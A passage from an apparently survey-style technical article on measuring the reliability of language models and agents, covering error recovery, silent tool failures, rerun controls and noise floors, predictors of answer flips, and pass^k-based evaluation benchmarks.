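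To estimate how much perfect recovery would help, Bang and colleagues took 83 tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed in ordinary runs. They returned the computer to an earlier point by replaying actions, then let the agent try again up to five times. The agent succeeded more often when it resumed from an earlier point than when it started over, whether that point was one step before the first error, chosen by a language model, or chosen at random. This advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew. The success of random starting points suggests that much of the gain comes from keeping correct work that the agent would otherwise have to repeat.

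Real recovery attempts were less effective. The table compares success on complete OSWorld tasks with and without a recovery procedure, averaged over two runs. The procedure used a summary of how the agent had reached the earlier state.

| Model | Without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% | 51.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% | 15.7% |

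Bang and colleagues conclude that accurate recovery helps and weak recovery can derail a run. The results point in that direction, but the changes are too small to settle the question with two runs per condition and standard deviations of up to 4.4 points. Individual cases show how weak recovery can cause harm. In one, a terminal window covered the screen after an imperfect recovery, but the agent assumed that the font menu it was supposed to have restored was still open, so it scrolled down to look for a font.

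### Open and silent tool failures

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares tool errors with false results, which come without a warning that something has failed. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks with simulated tools for travel, finance, shopping and other purposes. Each task requires a chain of at least five tool calls. In the altered versions, a tool on the chain returns either an error, such as "404 not found", or a properly formatted but wrong result, such as a negative number of items in stock. Some faults are temporary and disappear if the agent calls the tool again. If the fault is permanent, the agent must use another tool or, where none exists, stop and report the problem.

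Every model faced the same prepared faults, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that alerted it to possible tool failures. These are the success rates for two of the models, in percent:

| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 76.3 | 71.3 | 68.8 |
| Error message, temporary | 49.0 | 75.5 | 59.8 | 65.3 |
| Error message, permanent | 27.0 | 39.5 | 30.0 | 42.5 |
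| Wrong result, temporary | 5.8 | 27.8 | 6.8 | 43.3 |
| Wrong result, permanent | 6.0 | 25.3 | 9.0 | 34.0 |

When a call returned an error message, both models did much better if the fault was temporary, because trying again was enough. When a call returned a wrong result, they did about the same whether the fault was temporary or permanent. A second call would have returned the right value in the temporary cases, so the agents evidently seldom made one. They had more difficulty noticing the fault than finding a way around it.

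On tasks with temporary errors, the warning brought Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost back to its normal success rate, which shows that it could handle these errors but often didn't without the warning. The warning also helped both models with wrong results, though they still failed most of those tasks. MiniMax-M2.7, however, succeeded on about 9% of tasks with temporary wrong results whether or not it had the warning.

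In *AgentNoiseBench*, by contrast, error messages did more harm than false results. Differences in design may explain this. ToolMaze puts the false value at a step that the rest of the chain depends on, and usually offers a way around a tool that fails openly. In a customer-service task, some false details may not affect the request, but an agent that can't read the customer's order may be unable to continue. The harm a fault does depends on whether the agent notices it, needs the affected information, and can get that information elsewhere.

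### Small changes and gross errors

The size of a change is a poor guide to the harm it does. An invented theorem in the middle of a proof had less effect on reasoning models than a paraphrase that kept almost every detail. An agent failed more tasks with one outdated description of a room than with no description at all. In both comparisons, the more harmful change was also harder to recognise as a fault, and the results for silent tool failures fit the same pattern. But some models also fail when the fault is easy to recognise. Adding an unrelated encyclopedic paragraph that was clearly not mathematics caused QwQ-32B to fail many problems.

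Only some of these experiments are relevant to the small differences between two ordinary runs. Inserting a correct step from another model, paraphrasing the reasoning and changing the units all leave the reasoning valid. An observation that is one or two actions old is false, but a slow connection could produce it. Wikipedia paragraphs, scrambled text, wrong arithmetic and deliberate sabotage of a desktop are obvious errors. High recovery rates after them suggest that a model can notice such errors, but not that it will notice a plausible mistake of its own.

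A model's own mistakes may be harder for it to catch than inserted ones, because the weakness that caused them can also make them look right. When a model takes the wrong branch at a forking token, for instance, the new text follows naturally from what came before, without the abrupt change an inserted paragraph can cause. The 83 failed runs that Bang and colleagues resumed come closest to testing such mistakes, since the agent made them without interference. However, the researchers always restarted the agent from a point they had restored, so the experiment measures how much going back helps, not whether the agent can tell that it should. To estimate the two-state model's return rate for such mistakes, researchers would need to find the first mistake in many unaltered runs, resume each run several times from just after it, and count how many still reach the right result.

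## Telling fragility from chance, and predicting it

Many of the experiments above start with questions that a model answered correctly, change something, and count the new errors. Some of those errors would have appeared without any change, because the model's correct answers were partly luck. A measure of fragility has to leave those errors out.

### Why some correct answers fail with no perturbation

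Suppose a test has 100 questions. A model always answers 50 of them correctly and has a 60% chance of answering each of the other 50 correctly. A researcher runs the test, applies a perturbation that has no effect at all, and runs it again. On average, the results are:

| Chance of a correct answer | Questions | Correct in both runs | Correct, then wrong | Wrong, then correct | Wrong in both runs |
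|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 50 | 18 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 68 | 12 | 12 | 8 |

Accuracy is 80% both times. But of the 80 questions the model first answered correctly, it now gets 12 wrong, a harmful flip rate of 15%. Of the 20 it first got wrong, it now answers 12 correctly, or 60%. A researcher who followed only one of these groups would conclude that the perturbation broke correct answers or that it repaired wrong ones, depending on the group.

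Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. The 80 successes include 30 questions on which the model was lucky, and it won't be lucky on all of them again. If two runs are independent and the perturbation does nothing, then

expected harmful flip rate = (average of *p*(1 − *p*)) / (average of *p*)

where *p* is each question's correctness probability. Here that is 0.12 / 0.80 = 15%. The rate is zero only if the model answers every question either always or never correctly. Choosing questions more strictly reduces the effect but does not remove it. If the researcher keeps only questions that the model answered correctly three times in a row, about 61 remain, and the model will still get 7% of them wrong on the next run.

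The effect grows when a measure requires success in every version. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) defines retention as the share of initially correct questions that a model keeps answering correctly through up to eight presentations of the same question. In the example above, retention would fall to 64% by the eighth presentation even if presentation had no effect. The paper compares models only on questions that all of them first answered correctly, but some models may have got more of these right by chance than others.

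A similar problem arises with a model that always gives the same answer to the same text. Suppose it answers eight of ten wordings of every question correctly, and the two it gets wrong differ from question to question. If a researcher calls one wording the original and keeps only the questions the model got right in that wording, accuracy drops from 100% on the original to 78% on the other nine. The answers do depend on the wording, but the original wording was no better than the rest. If the researcher also included the questions the model got wrong in the original wording, gains and losses would balance, much as they did for GPT-4.1 when Faghih and colleagues reworded SimpleQA.

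A related error comes from trying several prompts and reporting only the best one's score, because part of that score is luck. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found in simulations that when the top two candidates were nearly equal, confidence intervals for the winner's score contained the true value up to 5.2 percentage points less often than they should have.

### The rerun control

In the 100-question example, rerunning the original questions as a control would also turn 15% of the correct answers wrong, so the perturbation explains none of the loss.

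Now suppose that the perturbation lowers the chance of success on the uncertain questions from 60% to 40%. The model then fails 18 of the 80 questions it first got right, or 22.5%, which is 7.5 percentage points more than in the control. Of the 20 it first got wrong, it answers 8 correctly, compared with 12 in the control. In total, it answers ten fewer questions correctly than in the control, six among its initial successes and four among its initial failures. A study that follows only the initial successes would miss the last four.

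The control must match the perturbed runs in everything except the perturbation. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) studies models that repeatedly read their own output, and reports that about 35% of unperturbed runs diverged from each other at a temperature of 0.8. This share depends on the temperature, so the paper recommends measuring it at the same setting as the perturbed runs before subtracting it from their divergence rate.

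Sometimes the control shows almost no variation. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 150 function-calling tasks from BFCL ten times at temperature zero on two Llama models hosted by Groq and on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The result changed between runs on only one task for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, three for the one with 70 billion, and four for Gemini. Results may have varied so little because function calls are short.

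Chen and colleagues also altered the text of each request in four ways, for example by collapsing its whitespace or adding a general instruction to use the tools. The table shows how often two runs of the same task had different results, as calculated from their published correlations and standard deviations.

| Model | Two reruns of the same text | Two altered versions (typical pair) |
|---|---|---|
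| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The alterations changed results more often than rerunning did for the small Llama model and for Gemini, but not for the large Llama model. Chen and colleagues report a much larger difference between the effects of rewording and rerunning, apparently because they compare how much single tasks vary across wordings with how much the whole score varies across reruns.

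A control for chance based on one rerun is itself uncertain. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), which studies how to choose a model for each question, estimates from two runs that 5.37% of results change by chance. The runs also differed in configuration, so that figure does not reflect chance alone. The paper's chosen policy beat the best single model by 17 questions, or 5.78%, which is only about one question more than the 5.37% estimate.

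Agents' longer outputs need a different kind of comparison. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), agents analysed ten datasets five times under each condition, and GPT-5-mini rated how similar pairs of analyses were at each of four stages, from choosing variables to drawing a conclusion. The researchers measured variation among runs of the same perturbed input separately from differences between perturbed and original runs. The final conclusion was the least stable stage on both measures.

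### Closed models and the order of options

Experiments on hosted models need a rerun control even under greedy decoding, because the provider's batching can change the rounding and therefore the tokens. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) measures how a change in batch size affects small classifiers that read a model's internal state. Its figures imply that the change altered the first 20 generated tokens in about 26% of cases in BF16, 4% in FP16 and none in FP32. A provider may also change the model or its settings between two requests. Chen and colleagues guarded against this by stopping an experiment if the served model's name changed.

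*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, October 2026) shows how much a rerun control can matter. The study rotated the options in multiple-choice questions so that each option appeared once under every letter. A question flips if the model chooses different content in different rotations. The study mainly tested 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks, reading off the most probable letter directly, which it assumes gives the same answer every time.

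One of those models, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, chose option A in all four rotations of a question about what type of energy a radiator gives off. Option A was "heat" in the original order and "electrical", "solar" or "light" in the other three, so the model answered correctly in the original order only because "heat" came first.

Closed models can give different answers when the same prompt is repeated, so Ok and colleagues tested three OpenAI models separately. They used only 535 questions from five MMLU subjects (abstract algebra, anatomy, college chemistry, computer security and global facts) and asked for a one-letter reply. They gave each model all four rotations once and the original order a second time.

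| Model | Different answer when asked again | Different answer in another order | Any change across the four orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% | 11.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% | 34.2% |

For Sol and Terra, reordering changed answers about as often as repeating the question unchanged did. For Luna, reordering changed them more often, by a statistically significant 4.2 points. The repeated question shows that the last column also includes chance variation, which has more opportunities to appear in four requests than in two. If Luna's answers to each unstable question vary between two options, asking the same question four times in the same order would produce a change on 29% to 32% of questions. Chance can therefore account for most of Luna's 34.2%.

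The result shows that flip rates for closed models can't be compared with those for open models unless both have a rerun control, and Ok and colleagues make no such comparison. It doesn't show that closed models are insensitive to order in general, because the questions come from one fairly old benchmark, the models had no room to write out their reasoning in the reply, and small effects are hard to detect when Sol changed only about nine answers on a rerun.

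### Repeated runs and the noise floor

A rerun control with one run per condition can also miss a real effect. In the example with 50 uncertain questions, suppose the perturbation raises the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 90% on 25 of them and lowers it to 30% on the other 25. On average, the model first answered 15 questions from each group correctly. It now fails 1.5 of the 15 that became easier and 10.5 of the 15 that became harder, again 12 in total. Average accuracy and both average flip rates are the same as if the perturbation had no effect, although the chance of a correct answer changed by 30 points on all 50 questions.

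Only repeated runs of each question reveal such changes, which is why Zhang and colleagues ran every question 20 times without their nonsense text and 20 times with it. Even then, some chance variation remains. For a question with a 60% chance of success, the difference between two sets of 20 runs has a standard error of

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 20) ≈ 0.155

or 15.5 percentage points. If the text had no effect, the 50 uncertain questions would still seem to change by about 12 points on average, in one direction or the other. The test as a whole would have an Instability of about 6 points and a Worst-tail Degradation of about 22 points, because sorting the questions by their measured change puts the unluckiest ones in the worst tenth.

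Zhang and colleagues estimate this noise floor with a bootstrap, a method that draws new samples from existing data:

1. Take a question's 20 results without the added text.
2. Draw from them at random, with replacement, to create a mock baseline and mock results for each of the ten blocks of text.
3. Do this for every question and calculate Instability and Worst-tail Degradation as if the mock results were real.
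4. Repeat the procedure 1,000 times, average the scores, and subtract the averages from the measured scores.

All the mock results come from runs without added text, so any difference between them is due to chance. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the measured Instability was 4.6 points and the noise floor was 2.2, leaving 2.4 points. About half of the apparent change was therefore due to chance, even with 40 runs of each question.

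The subtraction is approximate. If a question's accuracy really falls from 90% to 30%, chance makes the measured fall too large about as often as too small, so chance adds almost nothing to the average size of the change. The method still subtracts a full share of noise for that question, which tends to make the corrected score too low.

### Separate runs for selecting and measuring

Researchers can also choose questions with one set of runs and measure them with another, instead of subtracting the noise. In the first example, they would use one run to find the 80 questions the model answers correctly, then compare fresh runs of those questions with and without the perturbation. The model would get 85% right in both conditions, so the comparison would correctly show no effect.

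For Worst-tail Degradation, Zhang and colleagues randomly split each question's runs into two halves, each with runs from both conditions. They used one half to find the 10% of questions that lost the most and the other half to measure how much those questions lost. They then swapped the halves and averaged the results over 200 random splits. The table compares the two corrections on MMLU-Pro, in percentage points.

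| Model | Measured | Noise floor | After subtraction | Separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.6 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.8 | 10.6 | 26.2 | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.9 | 14.0 | 15.9 | 20.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.8 | 8.2 | 17.6 | 20.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 56.5 | 9.2 | 47.3 | 51.8 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers vary more than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's even without the added text, which makes DeepSeek seem more affected by that text. Subtracting this noise floor makes Gemini seem more affected, and with separate runs the two models are equally affected.

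Separate runs gave a higher estimate than subtraction in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, which is consistent with subtraction tending to remove too much. The estimate from separate runs is probably still somewhat low. It correctly measures the loss on the chosen questions, but because the selection is noisy, some of those questions will not truly be among the worst-affected tenth.

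Using separate runs also changed one of the study's main findings about which questions are at risk. Zhang and colleagues estimated GPT-5.4's uncertainty on 1,690 questions without the added text as *ŝ*(1 − *ŝ*), where *ŝ* is its share of correct answers. When they used all runs for both measures, the rank correlation between this uncertainty and the squared change in accuracy was 0.66.

Much of that correlation would appear even if the text had no effect. Results on an uncertain question vary more, so its measured accuracy changes more by chance. The uncertainty and the change in accuracy also both depend on the same baseline runs. If a model that is nearly always right happens to fail four of 20 baseline runs, the question looks uncertain and its accuracy seems to rise in later runs.

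To remove both effects, the researchers estimated uncertainty from about a third of the baseline runs. They divided the remaining runs into two groups, calculated the change in each, and multiplied the two changes instead of squaring one. Chance errors in the two groups are independent, so they average out, whereas squaring a single estimate would make every error positive. The correlation fell to 0.21.

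The true correlation is probably stronger than 0.21, because smaller groups of runs give noisier estimates. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even a perfect relationship would have produced a correlation of only about 0.43 with these data. They also simulated an equal shift in the odds of success on every question and got correlations close to zero, so the remaining correlation is not just due to success rates being able to change more on uncertain questions. Uncertainty helps identify questions whose results will change, but much less than the original 0.66 implies.

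### Predicting which answers will change

A useful warning would work before anyone tries a paraphrase. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, tested one on medical models that answer yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. If the model gives "yes" a probability of *p*, its predictive entropy is

*H* = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

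The entropy is highest, at 0.69, when *p* is 50%, and falls to 0.20 when *p* is 95%. When entropy is high, the two possible answers are nearly tied, so a small change in the wording is more likely to reverse the result.

The researchers mainly used a version of MedGemma, Google's 4-billion-parameter medical model, that they had trained to answer more consistently. They asked it 861 questions from PadChest, a Spanish X-ray collection, with about five paraphrases each. For 114 of the questions (13.2%), at least one paraphrase reversed the answer. Entropy predicted these flips with an AUROC of 0.823. On 196 questions from a second collection, the AUROC was 0.821.

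AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen question whose answer flips has higher entropy than a randomly chosen question whose answer doesn't. Ranking questions at random would give an AUROC of 0.5, and ranking every flip above every stable answer would give 1. A value of 0.823 means that the question whose answer flips has the higher entropy in about four out of five such pairs.

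When Sadanandan and Behzadan set aside the least certain fifth of the answers, the error rate among the rest fell from 8.6% to 3.3%, and the flip rate fell by about half, to 5.7%. But over a third of all flips were still among the answers they kept. Fewer than half of the answers they set aside would have flipped, so well under four in five of the warnings were correct.

A poor model can also have a high AUROC. Another medical model, LLaVA-RAD, answered "yes" to 89.6% of the questions before further training. Its answers rarely flipped, and the few that did were its least confident, so its AUROC was 0.95 even though the model was of little clinical use. After training, its AUROC was 0.83, similar to MedGemma's.

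Faulty paraphrases do not seem to explain the result. Some paraphrases changed what the question asked, for example from whether a condition was present to whether the doctor could rule it out. Excluding paraphrases that changed or reversed the question removed only ten of the 114 flips and left the AUROC at 0.826.

The option-order experiments show a similar signal. Ok and colleagues used the gap between the two most probable options in the original order to predict flips, with a median AUROC of 0.85 across their open models and benchmarks. Part of this might be circular, because the original answer also helps determine whether the question flips. But when they predicted only whether the answers in the other orders disagreed with one another, the AUROC was still 0.82. The gap can't identify every unstable answer, though, and users of a closed model may not be able to see the probabilities.

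### Change and error are different predictions

An answer that is likely to change is not necessarily likely to become wrong. If a question's chance of a correct answer is *p* before a perturbation and *q* after it, then for two independent runs

chance that correctness changes = *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*

chance that a correct answer becomes wrong = *p*(1 − *q*)

For a question with *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.7, correctness changes 58% of the time, mostly from wrong to correct. It changes from correct to wrong only 9% of the time.

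High entropy indicates a near-tie between answers, but not which one is right. Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's uncertainty and the direction of the change. Sadanandan and Behzadan count flips in either direction, so their 0.82 also reflects wrong answers that a paraphrase corrected. Entropy also detected initially wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.862. Wrong answers may have higher entropy and flip more often, so some of the success at predicting flips may come from detecting errors. Testing only initially correct answers would show how well entropy identifies the fragile ones.

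Making a model's answers more stable can also make its errors more consistent. Ok and colleagues asked each question with its options in a given order and in reverse, multiplied the two probabilities for each option, and chose the option with the largest product. This cut the number of questions with changing answers by about a third and raised average accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. But the share of questions on which a model chose the same wrong option in every order rose by 6.2 points. In about nine out of ten of the new cases, the model had already chosen that option most often. The gap between the top two options distinguished unstable answers from consistently wrong ones less well (AUROC 0.70) than from consistently right ones (0.88).

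*Test-Time Confidence Adaptation Under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) uses the stability of an agent's final answer to predict whether it is correct, not whether it will flip. The researchers studied small models that answer questions by searching for information. They kept each trajectory fixed up to the final answer, then had the model write five new short answers at a temperature of 1. If the agent originally answered "Paris", and four of the new answers are "Paris" and one is "Lyon", the original answer has 80% support and leads the runner-up by 60 percentage points. The researchers averaged these two figures with a third that measures how concentrated the answers are.

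On four sets of questions, this average predicted correctness with an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful runs. Simple predictors fitted to the stability figures before this training averaged an AUROC of 0.68 after it. The full method, which also used the model's internal state and statistics about the run, reached 0.72. The five extra answers added only about 46 tokens to trajectories that averaged more than 5,800.

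This check takes little compute, but it covers only the last step. If an agent has found the wrong document, it may give the same wrong answer five times. A full rerun might have led to a different search and a different answer, but this method never repeats the search. It therefore provides little evidence about whether the trajectory would withstand a perturbation.

Predictors may also need retesting whenever a model changes. A method called CCPS predicts correctness from how a model's internal state responds to small disturbances. Ren and colleagues fitted it to the original model, where its AUROC on one set of questions was 0.745. After the model underwent reinforcement learning, the AUROC was 0.491, no better than guessing. Agreement among the five answers held up better, probably because it is measured from the model's current output instead of relying on patterns learned from an earlier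 version.

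## How to evaluate reliability beyond a single run

Running each task once gives an estimate of an agent's average success rate. An evaluator has to repeat the tasks unchanged to learn whether the agent solves the same ones every time, and also vary the conditions to learn whether it still solves them when a user phrases a request differently or a tool fails.

### Two agents with the same accuracy

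Suppose two agents each average 80% on a test of 100 tasks. Agent A always solves the same 80 tasks and always fails the other 20. Agent B has an 80% chance of solving each task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in five attempts (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |
| Success in all five attempts (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |
| Standard deviation of the score between runs | 0 points | 4 points |

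For agent B, pass@5 is 1 − 0.2⁵ and pass^5 is 0.8⁵. Agent A is easier to manage, because its owner can find the 20 tasks it fails and give them to a person. Agent B may fail on any task, but it gains far more from retries if there is a way to check the results, such as automated tests for code. Without such a check, a high pass@5 is of little use, because nobody knows which of the five attempts to keep.

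Bjarnason and colleagues estimate both measures from *m* runs of each of *N* tasks. If the agent succeeds in *c*ᵢ of the runs of task *i*, then

pass@k = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [1 − C(*m* − *c*ᵢ, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)]

pass^k = (1/*N*) Σᵢ C(*c*ᵢ, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and it is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. Suppose an agent solves a task in eight of ten runs. Of the C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five runs, C(8, 5) = 56 include only successes, so the task contributes 56/252, or 22%, to pass^5. It contributes 100% to pass@5, because any five runs include at least three successes.

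Raising each task's observed success rate to the fifth power overestimates pass^5 on average, because lucky results raise the estimate more than unlucky ones lower it. With ten runs per task, the average estimate for agent B would be about 41% instead of 33%. The formulas above avoid this bias, but they need at least *k* runs of every task.

Real agents fall between A and B. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on an average attempt in R2E-Gym, the scaffold its developers had used to train it. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that it would solve 52.9% in at least one of five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. If the model had the same 34.4% chance of solving every task, these figures would be 88% and 0.5%, so some tasks are clearly much easier for it than others. Even so, about 55% of its successes came on tasks it would fail at least once in four further attempts.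 For the stronger Devstral-2 in the nano-agent scaffold, the same calculation puts this share at 23%.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Across the study's 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym averaged 23.9% at its recommended temperature, but single runs scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. A developer who ran this agent once before and once after a change that had no effect could have reported a gain of five points.

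The gap between best and worst tends to widen as runs accumulate, so the standard deviation is a better measure of spread. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Bjarnason and colleagues use it to calculate how many runs of each agent a comparison needs:

*n* ≥ 2 · [(*z*₁ + *z*₂) · *σ* / Δ]²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs, and Δ is the smallest true difference worth detecting. Setting *z*₁ to 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size Δ. With σ = 1.5 and Δ = 2, the result is 2 × (2.8 × 1.5 / 2)² ≈ 8.8, which rounds up to nine runs per agent.

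| True difference | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. The single-run entry assumes the evaluator already knows σ, which nobody can measure from one run.

These numbers are for a benchmark with 500 tasks. With 100 tasks of the same kind, the standard deviation would be about 3.4 points instead of 1.5 (√5 times as large), and detecting a five-point difference would take eight runs per agent instead of two.

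More runs also can't make up for a small set of tasks. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the average and the spread between runs imply that about half of the variance in outcomes comes from differences between tasks. Even with unlimited runs, its 34.4% average would have a standard error of about 1.5 points as an estimate of performance on similar tasks outside the benchmark.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't reduce the need for repeated runs. The standard deviation did not fall in any of the study's six pairings of model and scaffold, and DeepSWE-preview's accuracy with nano-agent dropped from 31.4% to 20.4%. An evaluation should therefore use the settings the agent will have in practice.

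### Varying the conditions

Rabanser and colleagues combined repeated runs with altered inputs to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistance that involves web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning, and on 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. The study excluded the other 24 because earlier work had found errors in them, such as wrong reference answers.

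Each agent ran every task five times unchanged. The researchers then changed one condition at a time:

| Condition | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Wording | GPT-4o wrote five versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments |
| Environment | The software renamed fields, changed date and time formats, and wrapped tool responses in an extra layer |
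| Faults | The software triggered a timeout, server error or similar fault on 20% of calls |

Outcome consistency is the average of (2*p̂* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p̂* is the share of successful runs on a task. Prompt robustness is accuracy on the reworded prompts divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Robustness to environment changes and to faults is calculated the same way. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability (how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results).

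Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over two years of releases, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most models scored close to 1 on robustness to faults and environment changes, but their sensitivity to rewording varied widely, especially on GAIA. The researchers suggest that a misreading matters less in τ-bench because the agent has only a few valid actions, whereas on the open web it can lead to an entirely different search.

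They call it counterintuitive that models cope with technical failures but not with rewording. But the fault test was milder than it sounds. In the paper's pseudocode, the software that triggers a fault also retries the call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. At a fault rate of 20%, an error therefore reaches the agent in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls, and an agent that makes ten calls would see no error in about 81% of its runs. Zhu and colleagues injected faults into steps that the task depended on and found far larger losses.

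The rewordings can also change a question's meaning, and the only filter the paper describes would not have caught this because it removed only formatting debris and very short texts. One question printed in the paper asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording mentions France and asks directly for the population of Paris, which leaves the agent little to work out. Such mistakes can make an agent look more robust than it is, while rewordings that lose information can make it look less robust.

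Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the live dashboard for this work, lists the same 15 agents. The newest are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from April and May 2026. According to the page, Claude Opus 4.8 has not yet been evaluated. Prompt robustness on the leaderboard ranges from 0.76 to 0.96, and outcome consistency from 0.55 to 0.87.

Reliability improves less than accuracy across the leaderboard, but the raw scores exaggerate the difference because reliability starts much closer to its maximum. Between the least and the most accurate agent, accuracy rises by 63 points, from 16.7% to 80.0%, and reliability rises by 0.16, from 0.69 to 0.85. As a share of the distance from the lower score to a perfect one, accuracy gains 76% and reliability 52%.

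### What the consistency and robustness scores miss

Because constant failure counts as perfect consistency, an agent can improve and still become less consistent by this measure. If its developers take it from solving nothing to solving each task half the time, its true consistency falls from 1 to 0. On Princeton University's tracker, the least accurate agent has a consistency of 0.80, while an agent with 62.2% accuracy has 0.69. Rabanser and colleagues also found that some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest tasks, probably because they reliably failed them.

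A broken test can also make agents look consistent. While checking their GAIA scaffold, the Princeton researchers found that agents failed every task with an Excel file because the software lacked a component for reading it. The formula would have given these failures a perfect consistency score because they happened every time.

A small number of runs inflates the score as well. With *K* runs per task, the expected measured value for a task with success probability *p* is

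(2*p* − 1)² + 4*p*(1 − *p*) / *K*

Agent B's true consistency is 0.36, but its score from five runs averages 0.49. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task should score 0 but averages 0.20. Scores in the preprint were too low instead, because its formula gave 0 to every task with mixed outcomes, even one that the agent solved in four of five runs. The published version gives that task 0.36, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

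Robustness ratios hide gains and losses that cancel out, and capping them at 1 also lowers the average score of an agent that rewording doesn't affect. By chance, such an agent will do slightly better on the rewordings about half the time and slightly worse the other half, and the cap removes only the gains. If agent B ran the 26 τ-bench tasks five times in each condition, its capped ratio would average about 0.975. A published score of 0.97 on so few tasks is therefore not evidence that an agent is fragile.

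### Does enough capability make these measures redundant?

Until accuracy is nearly perfect, improving it does not guarantee reliability, because two agents with the same score can fail in very different ways. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that solves every task is automatically consistent, but argue that this matters little in practice. Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep introducing harder benchmarks as models improve.

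Agents A and B show how different. Because the fifth power curves upwards, the average of *p*⁵ over tasks can't be lower than the fifth power of average accuracy, and it can't be higher than average accuracy itself. Pass^5 must therefore lie within these limits:

| Average accuracy | Lowest possible pass^5 | Highest possible pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 50% |
| 80% | 33% | 80% |
| 95% | 77% | 95% |
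| 99% | 95% | 99% |

An agent with 80% accuracy can have a wide range of pass^5 scores (the share of tasks it solves in all five runs), while 99% accuracy leaves only a narrow range. This applies only to repeated runs of the same input. An agent can solve 99% of tasks as written and many fewer after a harmless change in wording.

The tracker also contains pairs of agents with nearly equal accuracy but different reliability profiles. One agent with 50.3% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.55 and a prompt robustness of 0.96. Another, with 49.9% accuracy, scores 0.67 and 0.87 on the same measures. The first has the higher overall reliability, 0.80 against 0.77, even though its outcomes are less consistent. Comparing only their accuracy would miss these differences. Still, the six most accurate agents also have the six highest overall reliability scores, so capability and reliability are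 related.

### Increasing the stress in steps

Testing an agent under a single altered condition shows whether it gets worse, but not how much disturbance it can take. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) describes reliability as a surface *R*(*k*, *ε*, *λ*), whose value at each point is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed when the request is perturbed with strength *ε* and tools fail at a rate set by *λ*. At *ε* = 0.1, the changes include synonyms and different date formats. At 0.2, they also include irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections in the middle of the request. An attempt succeeds if the simulated database ends in the correct state, so agents may take any route to get there.

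A surface covers combinations of perturbations, so it can reveal interactions that separate tests of wording and faults would miss. Suppose rewording and faults each cut success from 100% to 90% on their own. If the two effects are independent, an agent facing both should succeed 81% of the time. A success rate of 60% would mean that each makes the other worse, for example because an agent that has misread a request can't tell which failed call to repeat.

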